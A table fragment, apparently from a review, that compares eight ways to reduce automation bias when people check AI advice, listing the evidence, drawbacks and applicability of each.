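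| 1. Make checking quicker than redoing the work, with direct links to evidence | Several experiments with favourable results | Sources can be false or irrelevant | Yes |
| 2. Hold people accountable for accuracy | Favourable results with students, but no significant effect on pilots | Takes time, and duration of the effect is unknown | Yes |
| 3. Ask for a judgement before showing advice | Fewer AI errors accepted in one experiment, but no benefit in two clinical tests | Takes time and may lead people to reject good advice | Yes |
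| 4. Show reasons for doubt when trust is high | Favourable results across the tasks in one article | Requires a way to estimate trust | Yes |
| 5. Explain automation bias to users | Fewer commission errors in one experiment | No effect on omission errors | Yes, if users know what came from the AI |
| 6. Add a separate reviewer with different evidence | Sound arithmetic and indirect evidence, but no direct test | More false alarms, and less benefit if both people miss the same errors | Yes |
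| 7. Record what came from the AI, or show similarity while writing | Greater awareness among four students, with no count of errors | May encourage paraphrasing instead of checking | Mainly if people forget or overlook the source |
| 8. Use role checks | Proposed but untested | May become a routine that people ignore | Mainly if people stop seeing the AI as separate |
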